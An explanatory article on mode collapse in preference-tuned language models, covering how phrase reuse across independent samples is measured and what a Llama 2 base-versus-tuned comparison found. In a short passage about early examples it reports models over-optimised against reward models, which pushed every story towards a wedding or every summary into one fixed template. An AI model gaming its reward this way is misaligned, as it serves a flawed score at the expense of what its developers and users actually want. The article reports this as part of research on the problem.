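# Mode collapse and repeated phrases in RLHF-tuned language models: how reuse across independent samples is measured and what it shows

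## What is mode collapse, and what counts as repetition across samples?

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its probability on a few outputs even though many others would be acceptable. It is easiest to see when someone asks the same model the same question many times. A base model, trained only to predict the next piece of existing text, tends to give answers that share little wording. A model further trained on human preferences tends to repeat the same phrases across its answers. The invented answers below illustrate this pattern for the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?"

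| Sample | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | My daughter asked me this on the way to school and I had to look it up. | Leaves change colour in autumn because trees stop producing chlorophyll, the pigment that gives leaves their green colour. |
| 2 | Chlorophyll breaks down as the nights get longer, and the yellow underneath shows through. | Leaves change colour in autumn because trees stop producing chlorophyll, the green pigment they use to capture sunlight. |
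| 3 | Why do some trees keep theirs? Answers on page 14. | In autumn, as the days get shorter, trees stop producing chlorophyll, the pigment that gives leaves their green colour. |

Each of the tuned answers is fine on its own, but the first and third share a run of twelve words, the first and second share a run of eleven, and all three contain "trees stop producing chlorophyll, the". Researchers call a run of n consecutive words or tokens an n-gram, so that string is a 5-gram. Phrase reuse means that the same n-gram appears in several independent samples for one prompt. The base model's second answer gives much the same explanation as the tuned model's answers but shares no run of more than two words with them, so answers can have similar content without reusing phrases.

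Giving the same answer in every sample is not a problem when a question has only one right answer. For example, a model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed in any meaningful sense.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the next-token distribution. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the steps, in the formulation of Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*:

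$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Repetition of long phrases is a sensitive sign of concentration because a phrase's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If each token in a ten-token phrase has probability 0.99, the model will complete the phrase in about 90% of the samples that reach its beginning. At 0.7 per token, it will do so in about 3%.

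Two samples are independent when the model generates each from the prompt alone, with fresh random draws. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) writes the k samples for a prompt x as $y_1,\dots,y_k\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$, where π is the model's distribution over complete responses. Ten separate requests for a joke produce independent samples, but ten jokes in a single reply are not independent, because the model has the first nine in its context when it produces the tenth. The model cannot copy from one independent sample while generating another, so whatever they share comes from the distribution.

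Two common settings alter the draw. Temperature, t, divides the model's raw scores u before they become probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j\exp(u_j/t)}$$

At temperature t = 1, the distribution stays as the model computed it. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and the only other token has 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.99 and 0.01, while raising it to 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25.

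Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, removes the tail of the distribution by keeping only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws from that set. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it after they found that plain sampling from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave incoherent text, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a real chance of drawing a bad one. With p = 0.9 and four candidates at 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the first three are kept. If a single token already has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only one kept, and that step is no longer random. Nucleus sampling therefore makes an already concentrated model more repetitive across samples than sampling from its full distribution would.

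### From base model to tuned model

Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after the base stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the model to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors also ranked alternative model answers to some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt with one answer and outputs a score meant to predict human preference. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the SFT model to produce higher-scoring answers, using 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. The whole procedure is called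 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A model under this pressure can drift towards text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, which charges the model at each token for moving away from the SFT model. In general form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r is the reward, π_ref the reference model and β the price of departure. The KL divergence is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

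$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with Z(x) as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward higher by β, that answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The smaller the β, the smaller the difference in score that produces this effect.

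*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same solution with fewer steps. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The loss function includes the reference model, so the KL constraint still applies implicitly.

### Repetition within an answer, across samples and across prompts

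People call a model repetitive for at least three reasons. One is within-sample repetition, where an n-gram occurs more than once in a single output. In one extreme case reported by Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2 printed the name of a Mexican university over and over under beam search, a procedure that looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing at random. They also found that each occurrence of a phrase raised the probability of another, which sustains the loop. Base models do this too, and it is visible in a single output.

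An answer may be fluent and free of internal repetition even though ninety other answers to the same prompt contain one of its sentences. Counting repeated phrases within each answer would miss this reuse across samples.

A model can also repeat stock phrases and habits across prompts. The essayist Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, describes a recognisable "ChatGPTese" and models that steer poems towards rhyme when the user has asked for none. This kind of repetition is easier to notice because regular users see it in answers on unrelated subjects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes "within-prompt" from "across-prompt" diversity. Within-prompt diversity means variety among the separate samples for one prompt, not variety inside a single text.

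A user who asks a question once sees only one answer and can't tell whether the model would give it ninety times in a hundred or just once. A teacher who receives thirty essays on one question is better placed to notice repetition than any of the thirty pupils who asked a chatbot for help. Quality checks that grade each answer separately can't detect repetition either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes mode collapse as a silent measurement failure because the collapsed outputs are good on the dimensions that a per-output metric scores, and the loss appears only in properties of the whole distribution.

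One partial exception is an interface that displays token probabilities, which can reveal concentration in a single answer. Such an interface helped bring the term "mode collapse" to language models.

### Where the term comes from

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on image generators. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks compete. The generator turns random numbers z into images x, and the discriminator tries to tell these from real images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues warned against training the generator too far without updating the discriminator, because the generator might then map too many values of z to the same x. They called this "the Helvetica scenario".

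Goodfellow's later tutorial, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), treats this as another name for mode collapse, where a mode is a peak of a probability distribution. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common: the generator makes many images with the same colours or textures, or many views of the same dog. Partial collapse is the closer parallel to text in which whole phrases recur while the words around them vary. However, an observer of a GAN of this kind has only the samples to examine, because the model gives no explicit probability for an image. A language model computes the probability of every token, so an observer can also look for concentration in those probabilities.

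The pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term to language models in a widely read November 2022 post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared davinci, an original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. At temperature 1, the tuned model answered the question "Are bugs real?" almost identically each time, saying that there is no one answer. Many of the tokens had probabilities above 99%. The model answered "Are AIs real?" with nearly the same template, so it reused text across prompts as well as across samples.

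In the best-known example, models were asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. Across differently worded prompts, the tuned model's top choice, usually 97, 33 or 42, took between about 10% and 70% of the probability, whereas an even spread would give each integer about 1%. To try to rule out the possibility that the model was imitating people, who are bad at choosing random numbers, janus used prompts in which a fair die supplied the number, and the tuned model's distribution stayed lopsided. A prompt that imitated a Python interpreter produced a fairly flat distribution, so the collapse depended on the format of the request.

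janus also tested whether the tuned model was simply a base model at a lower temperature. If so, a higher setting should restore the variety. A temperature of 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into word salad, and until it did so it still followed the familiar template. In another test janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue from there. The continuation accommodated the change and then often returned to the old ending, once word for word. These are hand-picked demonstrations on a small number of prompts, without a count over many samples. They do make a plain temperature effect an unlikely explanation for this model.

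The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Within two weeks, janus wrote in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A commenter on the update used documentation that OpenAI had just released to identify the method as "FeedME", supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the first model in the series trained with PPO against a reward model, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also states.

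The most famous early example of "RLHF mode collapse" came from a model without RLHF. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, disputes that RLHF is especially likely to cause the problem. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly to the early example. According to another comment under the update, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs used for its supervised fine-tuning came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, supervised fine-tuning may have copied a narrowness that RLHF produced, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

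janus had separate evidence about reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, recounted that a team there once accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the transition made sense; at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began a new one about a wedding. The account is second-hand and has no figures, the prompts all came from a fiction dataset, and a sentiment score is a much cruder target than a general preference for good answers. A documented case, which janus took from an appendix to OpenAI's work on summarisation, did use human feedback. There a model pushed too far against its reward model wrote summaries to one fixed template, complete with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

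### One name, several measurements

Weddings, the number 97 and a repeated sentence about chlorophyll need different measures. For the number, the natural measure is token entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when a few tokens have most of it. An even spread over the 101 integers has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If 97 had a 70% probability and the other integers shared the rest evenly, the entropy would be about 2.9 bits. The 2023 reply to janus defines mode collapse as a large rise in confidence and fall in entropy.

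Measuring phrase reuse requires many finished samples. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) counted n-grams over 100 samples per prompt and found that an RLHF-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 reused long phrases far more than its base model did. Other researchers compare the meaning of outputs, usually by converting each text into a vector, called an embedding, and measuring the distances between vectors. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines collapse as outputs that are more similar to one another, on average, than the texts in a target set. It also reports that some models err in the opposite direction, with outputs more varied than the target.

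Practical advice mixes these quantities. To detect collapse during training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring the share of unique 4-grams across responses to one prompt, the spread of rewards, the spread of response lengths and the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from the reference, and a model can move a long way without its responses becoming less varied.

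The measures can also disagree about the same outputs. A commenter on the 2023 reply pointed out that the wedding stories might each have many plausible tokens at every step, so their average token entropy would look normal even though they all ended in a wedding. Phrase counts could also miss this similarity if the weddings were described in different words. Conversely, a model that opens every answer with the same sentence but varies the rest would score high on phrase reuse, though its answers might still differ a good deal in meaning. A report that a model has "collapsed" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the measure and the standard of comparison.

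## How is phrase reuse across samples counted?

The basic method is to list the phrases in every sample and count how many samples contain each phrase. It has five steps:

1. Draw K independent samples for one prompt, all with the same sampling settings.
2. Split each sample into tokens or words.
3. List the n-grams in each sample and delete duplicates, so that the sample becomes a set of different n-grams.
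4. For each n-gram g, count the samples whose sets contain it. This count is the document frequency, df(g).
5. Compute a statistic from these counts, do the same for every other prompt, and average the results.

Li and colleagues counted n-grams this way for 80 prompts, with 100 samples per prompt and n set to 5, 10, 25 and 50.

The second step requires choosing how to split and clean the text. A token is often shorter than a word, so a run of ten tokens usually covers fewer than ten words. Differences in capitalization and punctuation can also prevent a match unless the program lowercases the text and strips punctuation first. These choices matter most when the models come from different families, because their tokenizers may split the same sentence differently. A base model and the model tuned from it normally share a tokenizer.

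The fifth step keeps the prompts apart until the end. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, write this kind of average for any diversity measure D as

$$\text{PerInputDiversity}_D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D(O_i)$$

where O_i is the set of samples for prompt i and N is the number of prompts. They used 500 prompts with 16 samples each. For what they call cross-input diversity, they took only the first sample for each prompt and applied D once to that pool. Phrase reuse is a per-input quantity.

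### Three statistics

The simplest statistic is the largest reuse share, the fraction of samples that contain the most common n-gram:

$$\frac{\max_g df(g)}{K}$$

The measure can't fall below 1/K, because every n-gram counted occurs in at least one of the K samples. It depends on a single n-gram, so a fixed opening sentence brings it to 100% even if the rest of the text varies freely.

A histogram of df shows how many n-grams occur in exactly one sample, how many in exactly two, and so on up to K. A reader can then tell whether the most common n-gram is an isolated case. Li and colleagues drew theirs on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the few widely shared n-grams visible beside the many that occur in a single sample.

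The third statistic is the mean number of n-grams that two samples have in common. An n-gram found in df(g) samples is common to every pair among them, so the mean is

$$\frac{\sum_g\binom{df(g)}{2}}{\binom{K}{2}}$$

Widely shared phrases dominate the mean number of shared n-grams per pair. With 100 samples there are 4,950 pairs. An n-gram in 60 samples is shared by 1,770 pairs and adds 0.36 to the mean, while one in two samples adds 0.0002.

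The tuned model's three invented answers about autumn leaves can serve as a small test. Counted in words, without capitals or punctuation, they contain 28 different 5-grams. Fourteen occur in one answer, thirteen in two, and one, "trees stop producing chlorophyll the", in all three. Longer n-grams give lower figures:

| n | Largest reuse share | Mean shared n-grams per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.3 |
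| 10 | 67% | 1.7 |
| 12 | 67% | 0.3 |
| 13 | 33% | 0 |

The base model's three answers share no 5-gram, so their largest reuse share is 33%, the minimum for three samples, and their mean overlap per pair is 0.

### What short and long n-grams detect

The largest reuse share cannot rise as n grows, because every sample that contains a given 10-gram also contains its first five tokens. The likely reason for a match changes with n.

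Many shared 5-grams are ordinary connecting phrases or echoes of the prompt. For example, two people independently answering Li and colleagues' prompt about the main differences between Python and JavaScript might both write "the main differences between Python and JavaScript". A shared 10-gram covers most of a clause and is less likely to be a coincidence. Li and colleagues estimate that a 25-gram is about a sentence. A shared 50-gram usually means the model has reproduced a whole passage.

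Counts of long n-grams miss reuse in short texts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, when asked for a short description of an iPhone case collection, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" (five words) and "with bold, eye-catching" (three words). Two Qwen models returned the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The motto has nine words, so a count of 10-word runs would find no overlap between the two identical outputs.

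Neighbouring n-grams also overlap, so a shared run of L tokens contains L − n + 1 of them. A shared 25-token sentence adds 21 5-grams, 16 10-grams and one 25-gram to the shared counts. The mean per pair therefore reflects how much text two samples share rather than the number of separate phrases. For example, 16 shared 10-grams may come from one sentence or from 16 scattered phrases.

### Three models with the same share of unique n-grams

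Many evaluations report only the unique n-gram proportion, which is the number of distinct n-grams in a pool divided by the total number of n-grams. An artificial example shows how much this figure can leave out. Three models each produce four samples of five n-grams each.

- Model A has one n-gram that occurs in all four samples.
- Model B has three n-grams that each occur in two samples: one in samples 1 and 2, one in samples 1 and 3, and one in samples 3 and 4.
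- Model C repeats one n-gram four times inside a single sample, as the 2-gram "very very" does in "very very very very very well".

All other n-grams are unique. Each pool has 20 n-grams, of which three repeat an earlier one, so 17 are different.

| Statistic | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique n-gram proportion | 17/20 | 17/20 | 17/20 |
| Largest reuse share | 100% | 50% | 25% |
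| Mean shared n-grams per pair | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Model A uses the same phrase in every sample, while Model C repeats itself only within one answer. Deleting duplicates inside each sample before computing the proportion would raise Model C to 17/17, but Models A and B would still tie at 17/20, because three repeats of one phrase lower the proportion as much as one repeat each of three phrases.

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes a separate measure for loops within one output, seq-rep-n, which is 1 minus the proportion of unique n-grams in a single sequence. It is 0.6 for Model C's looping sample and 0 for every other sample in the example.

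### Distinct-n and its correction for length

The unique n-gram proportion is better known as distinct-n:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all }n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-n comes from work on early neural chatbots. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) reports that four stock replies, among them "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the responses of a model trained on film subtitles. To measure how varied the responses were, the researchers divided the number of distinct words, and of distinct word pairs, by the total number of generated words. They pooled one reply to each of many messages, so the original metric measured repetition across replies to different inputs.

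Distinct-n usually falls as the text gets longer, because a long text keeps returning to common words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD. Instead of dividing the number of different tokens, N, by the total number of tokens, C, they divide it by the number of different tokens that C random draws would produce on average. If each of the V entries in a vocabulary is equally likely at every draw, a given entry stays undrawn with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. This gives

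$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Suppose a pool of 30,000 tokens contains 3,000 different ones, and the vocabulary has 30,522 entries, a size that Liu and colleagues suggest as a common standard. Distinct-1 is 3,000 / 30,000, or 0.10. Drawing 30,000 tokens at random from the vocabulary would produce about 19,100 different ones, so EAD is 3,000 / 19,100, or about 0.16.

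Liu and colleagues compared both scores with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. Two systems tied at 2.35 on distinct-1, but EAD scored the one with longer replies higher (5.23 to 4.80), as did the raters (5.35 to 5.08). Across all ten systems, EAD modestly improved the correlation with human ratings, from 0.67 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.56 to 0.60 on another. The correction wrongly assumes that all words are equally likely, and on Twitter data EAD still fell as texts got longer.

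For longer n-grams, the effect depends on V. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets V to the number of possible n-grams, which is the vocabulary size raised to the power n. With the vocabulary above, that is over 900 million even for n = 2. Almost nothing repeats in 30,000 draws from so many possibilities, so the expected number of different n-grams is close to 30,000 and EAD is almost the same as distinct-n. If V stays at 30,522 instead, the score can exceed 1, because most long n-grams in a text are different. An EAD figure for n above 1 is therefore hard to interpret without the value of V.

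Kirk and colleagues average EAD over n from 1 to 5, as do Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* A shared sentence of 25 tokens affects this average only through its n-grams of one to five tokens. Like distinct-n, EAD gives Models A, B and C the same score, because it depends only on N, C and V.

### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score from machine translation. It measures what fraction of a text's n-grams also occur in at least one reference text, combines the fractions for several values of n, usually 1 to 4, and penalises texts that are shorter than the references. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, applied it to a model's own output. They scored each text with all the other texts as references and averaged the scores. For a set of samples S, Self-BLEU is

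$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\;S\setminus\{s\})$$

A high score means little variety. Zhu and colleagues tested six text generators trained on image captions. When they counted n-grams of up to two words, the scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, too narrow a spread to distinguish the models well. With n-grams of up to five words, they ranged from 0.41 to 0.78.

Self-BLEU ignores loops within a sample, so it doesn't count Model C's loops as repetition across samples. However, it can rank Models A and B in the wrong order, because a match in one other sample counts as much as a match in all of them. In each of Model A's samples, one n-gram in five has a match, so the fraction is 0.2. In Model B, samples 1 and 3 each have two matched n-grams and samples 2 and 4 each have one, so the average is 0.3. Model B therefore scores as more repetitive, although none of its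 phrases occurs in more than half of the samples.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), a comparison of diversity scores with a software package, describes Self-BLEU as a comparison of all pairs of texts. When each text is compared with one reference at a time, the averages become 0.2 for Model A and 0.1 for Model B. Two programs that both report "Self-BLEU" could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders. The running time also grows with the square of the number of texts, which is a problem for a large corpus but not for 100 samples.

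### Compression ratio

A compression program offers a faster test. The analyst joins all samples into one file, compresses it with a standard program such as gzip, and computes

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\text{size of the original file}}{\text{size of the compressed file}}$$

gzip belongs to the Lempel–Ziv family of methods, which replace a string that has already occurred with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence. In such schemes, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) puts it, repeated subsequences determine compression performance. The more a model repeats itself, the higher the ratio. Some researchers read the scale the other way: in *SPA* (2026), a study of synthetic training text, lower values stand for more redundancy. A table of compression ratios needs a note on which direction means more repetition.

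Ordinary prose compresses well too, because letters and common words recur, so only the differences between compression ratios are informative. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports ratios for news summaries cut to equal length: 2.19 for journalists, 2.29 for GPT-4 and 2.96 for Llama 2.

The compression ratio doesn't distinguish loops within a sample from reuse across samples, or show how many samples share a phrase. gzip also detects repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words of English. A hundred answers of 300 words each come to 30,000 words, so a phrase shared only by the first and last answers has no effect, while the same phrase in two neighbouring answers lowers the compressed size. The result therefore depends on the order of the samples.

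The same package can compress a sequence of grammatical labels, such as noun, verb and adjective, instead of the words. This detects repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ.

### Self-repetition

Self-repetition is the closest of these measures to a count of df. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, introduced it to study summaries of different documents. Their score for a whole dataset is the share of summaries that contain at least one n-gram of four or more words that also occurs in another summary. For a single summary i they compute

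$$R_i=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k}N_k\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the repeated n-grams in the summary and N_k is the number of summaries that contain the k-th of them.

The method revealed some oddly repeated phrases. For example, a model trained to summarise scientific papers wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 news summaries, including one about a murderer facing life in prison.

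The dataset score quickly approaches 100%, though. On scientific papers, it was 99% for human abstracts and for all three models that Salkar and colleagues tested. The score is even more likely to reach 100% when all the samples come from a single prompt, since they share a topic and often repeat the prompt's words. In the artificial example, every sample from Models A and B contains a shared n-gram, so both models score 100%.

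The term "self-repetition" now refers to three different quantities. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* uses the formula for single texts but counts only the other texts that contain the n-gram. Each sample from Model A therefore scores log 4 (1.39), compared with log 5 (1.61) under Salkar and colleagues' version. *SPA* defines self-repetition as the proportion of repeated 4-grams in the whole corpus.

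The 2024 comparison recommends reporting compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU together, along with text length, because these scores correlate only weakly or moderately with one another. Its evidence is one summary per article from each of six models. The same correlations may not hold among repeated samples for one prompt, which have far more in common from the start.

### Longest common substring

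All the n-gram counts require the analyst to choose n in advance. Measuring the longest common substring, which is the longest run of tokens that two samples share, avoids that choice. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses this measure to check whether a set of generated texts is varied enough for an experiment. The study plots, for every length N, the fraction of pairs whose longest shared run has at least N tokens. It plots the same curve for pairs of existing texts as a baseline.

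The measure uses only one shared run of words per pair, so two answers that share a single twelve-word phrase get the same value as two that share six such phrases. Because it compares samples in pairs, it also can't distinguish one phrase that all samples share from many phrases that different pairs share.

### Small changes, word order and alignment

Whatever the value of n, exact n-gram matching is sensitive to small variations and ignores order, two faults that Li and colleagues note.

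Exact matching can miss reuse when only one word changes. Suppose two samples share a 25-word sentence except for the thirteenth word. That change removes 5 of the 21 shared 5-grams, 10 of the 16 shared 10-grams and the only shared 25-gram. If a model writes the same sentence in every sample but chooses independently between two equally likely synonyms at three places, the sentence has eight versions. The largest reuse share for the full sentence then falls from 100% to about 12.5%, although a reader would still recognise the sentence every time. Salkar and colleagues encountered this problem with the phrase "The past few years have seen a dramatic increase", which appeared in a dozen news summaries and, with slight variations, in others.

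The second fault is that treating each sample as a set discards the order of its phrases. A model that always makes the same three points in the same words has the same df values whether it follows a fixed outline or shuffles the points.

Edit distance, which compares two texts at a time, avoids both faults. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) counts the fewest token deletions, insertions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, then divides by the length of the longer text. The average over all pairs is close to 0 for near-identical samples and close to 1 for very different ones. The sentence with one changed word has a distance of 1/25, or 0.04. Rearranging the sentences would raise the distance. The average doesn't show which passages match or how many samples share them.

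Aligning all samples at once keeps that information. An alignment program writes each sample on its own row and inserts gaps so that matching text falls into the same columns. The tuned model's answers line up like this:

| Sample | Opening | Shared phrase | Insertion | Match | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves change colour in autumn because | trees stop producing chlorophyll, the | – | pigment | that gives leaves their green colour. |
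| 2 | Leaves change colour in autumn because | trees stop producing chlorophyll, the | green | pigment | they use to capture sunlight. |
| 3 | In autumn, as the days get shorter, | trees stop producing chlorophyll, the | – | pigment | that gives leaves their green colour. |

In the second answer, the extra word "green" interrupts the exact match. The alignment puts "green" in its own column, so "pigment" lines up in all three rows. The columns also preserve order, so we can see that two answers share an opening, all three share the middle, and a different two share the ending. An analyst can count reuse column by column and see where in the text it occurs. Li and colleagues aligned their samples with software built for comparing biological sequences, then searched for anchor spans, which are long strings that many samples share at the same aligned place.

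*Beyond One Output* (2026) argues for showing users this kind of structure directly, because a single diversity score hides how samples branch, converge and repeat. However, a table of rows and columns can miss some repetition because each row must keep its words in their original order. If two samples contain the same two paragraphs in opposite orders, the table can align only one of them, while a plain n-gram count would find both.

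## What did the Llama 2 comparison of base and tuned models find?

Li and colleagues applied these methods to Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family, and published their results in July 2024. They took 80 short prompts from a dataset made for Vicuna, an early open-source chatbot. For each prompt, they drew 100 independent continuations from each of four models, the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion (7B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. In the tuned models, the most common 10-gram for a prompt appeared in an average of 60% of that prompt's samples.

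### Matching the models on variety

Tuned models produce fewer different n-grams overall, so one would expect them to share more phrases too. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a tuned model reuses more text than a base model whose output is about equally varied. They therefore looked for values of p, the nucleus sampling cutoff, at which the two models have a similar proportion of unique n-grams. Their figures for 4-grams are:

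| p | 70B base | 70B tuned | 7B base | 7B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 38.33% | 32.03% | 28.50% | 32.62% |
| 0.7 | 48.54% | 36.31% | 39.79% | 36.32% |
| 0.8 | 63.34% | 39.77% | 59.04% | 41.21% |
| 0.9 | 80.78% | 44.17% | 82.79% | 45.14% |
| 1.0 | 94.22% | 53.23% | 95.86% | 56.26% |

The appendix doesn't specify which texts were pooled, but the pool is almost certainly the 100 samples for one prompt. At p = 1.0, the number of distinct tokens in the 70B base model's pool is 15.69% of the total number of tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, so a pool of all 8,000 texts could reach that percentage only if the average text were at most about 25 tokens long.

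With p at 0.9, 80.78% of the 70B base model's 4-grams are unique, compared with 44.17% of the 70B tuned model's. Raising p for the tuned model can't close this gap, because its proportion reaches only 53.23% even when nothing is cut off. Lowering p to 0.7 for the base model closes most of the gap by reducing its proportion to 48.54%. Li and colleagues settled on 0.9 for the tuned models and 0.7 for the base models.

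The table also shows that changing p affects the tuned models much less than the base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) suggest in *LLM Probability Concentration* that this is because a tuned model has few plausible next tokens at each step, so the cutoff removes little.

The match is approximate. At 70B, the base model is still slightly more varied for every n-gram length from 1 to 4. At 7B, the two models tie on unique 2-grams, at 17.29% each, but the base model has fewer unique 4-grams (39.79% against 45.14%). The 7B comparison is therefore the stricter one, because the base model starts with less varied 4-grams. Interpolating between the table's rows suggests that matching 4-grams exactly would need a p of about 0.66 for the 70B base model and 0.73 for the 7B one. Li and colleagues report the same pattern of reuse in their charts for other models.

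Two models with equal proportions of unique 4-grams can still repeat themselves in different ways, as the artificial example of Models A, B and C showed. *The Activity Geometry of Discrete Generative Sampling* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two main sources of repetition. For sequences of equal length,

$$1-D_4=R_4+C_4,\qquad R_4=1-\frac{\sum_s u_s}{T},\qquad C_4=\frac{\sum_s u_s-U}{T}$$

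Here u_s is the number of different 4-grams in sequence s, U is the number of different 4-grams in all sequences combined, T is the total number of 4-gram positions, and D₄ = U/T is the pooled unique proportion. R₄ measures repetition within sequences, and C₄ measures reuse across them.

For the 70B models at the chosen settings, 1 − D₄ is about 51% for the base model and 56% for the tuned one. Suppose, for illustration, that repetition within single answers accounts for 20 points of the base model's total and 5 points of the tuned model's. Reuse across samples would then be 31% for the base model and 51% for the tuned one, even though the totals are close.

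Li and colleagues do not report this split. Base models tend to loop when the sampling settings leave little randomness, so some of the repetition at p = 0.7 probably comes from loops inside single answers. If so, the base model matched the tuned model's total with less reuse across samples, and the setting of 0.7 is a weaker control than it appears. It still makes a difference between the models harder to detect, since Li and colleagues report larger differences when both use the same p.

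### How many samples share a phrase

Almost twice as many tuned samples as base samples shared a 10-gram. If that comparison uses the same quantity as the 60% figure, the most common 10-gram appeared in slightly more than 30% of the base samples. For 25-grams, the tuned models' figure was a quarter. The chart the paper refers to here counts the samples that contain the single most common n-gram, although the paper's wording, that a quarter of outputs "share at least one 25-gram", could also describe pairs of samples that each share a different 25-gram.

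These percentages correspond to fairly small differences in probability at each token. If every sample reached the beginning of the phrase, the average probability per token would have to be about 0.95 for a 10-gram to appear in 60% of samples or a 25-gram in a quarter of them. For a 10-gram in 30% of samples, the average would be about 0.89. Over 25 tokens, an average of 0.95 produces the complete phrase 28% of the time, and 0.89 produces it 5% of the time. Some samples never reach the phrase, so the probabilities within it must be higher than these averages.

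The tuned models also repeat 10-grams other than the most common one. In the histogram of document frequencies, they have far more 10-grams that occur in many samples than the base models do. Li and colleagues add that the sharing also occurs in the middle of the answers.

Copying from the prompt may explain part of the base models' figure of about 30%, which is high for text that is supposed to vary freely. The question "What are the main differences between Python and JavaScript programming languages?" has eleven words, so any two samples that repeat it in full share two runs of ten words. A tuned model that begins its answer by restating the question would also add to the count. Li and colleagues describe no step that removes n-grams copied from the prompt.

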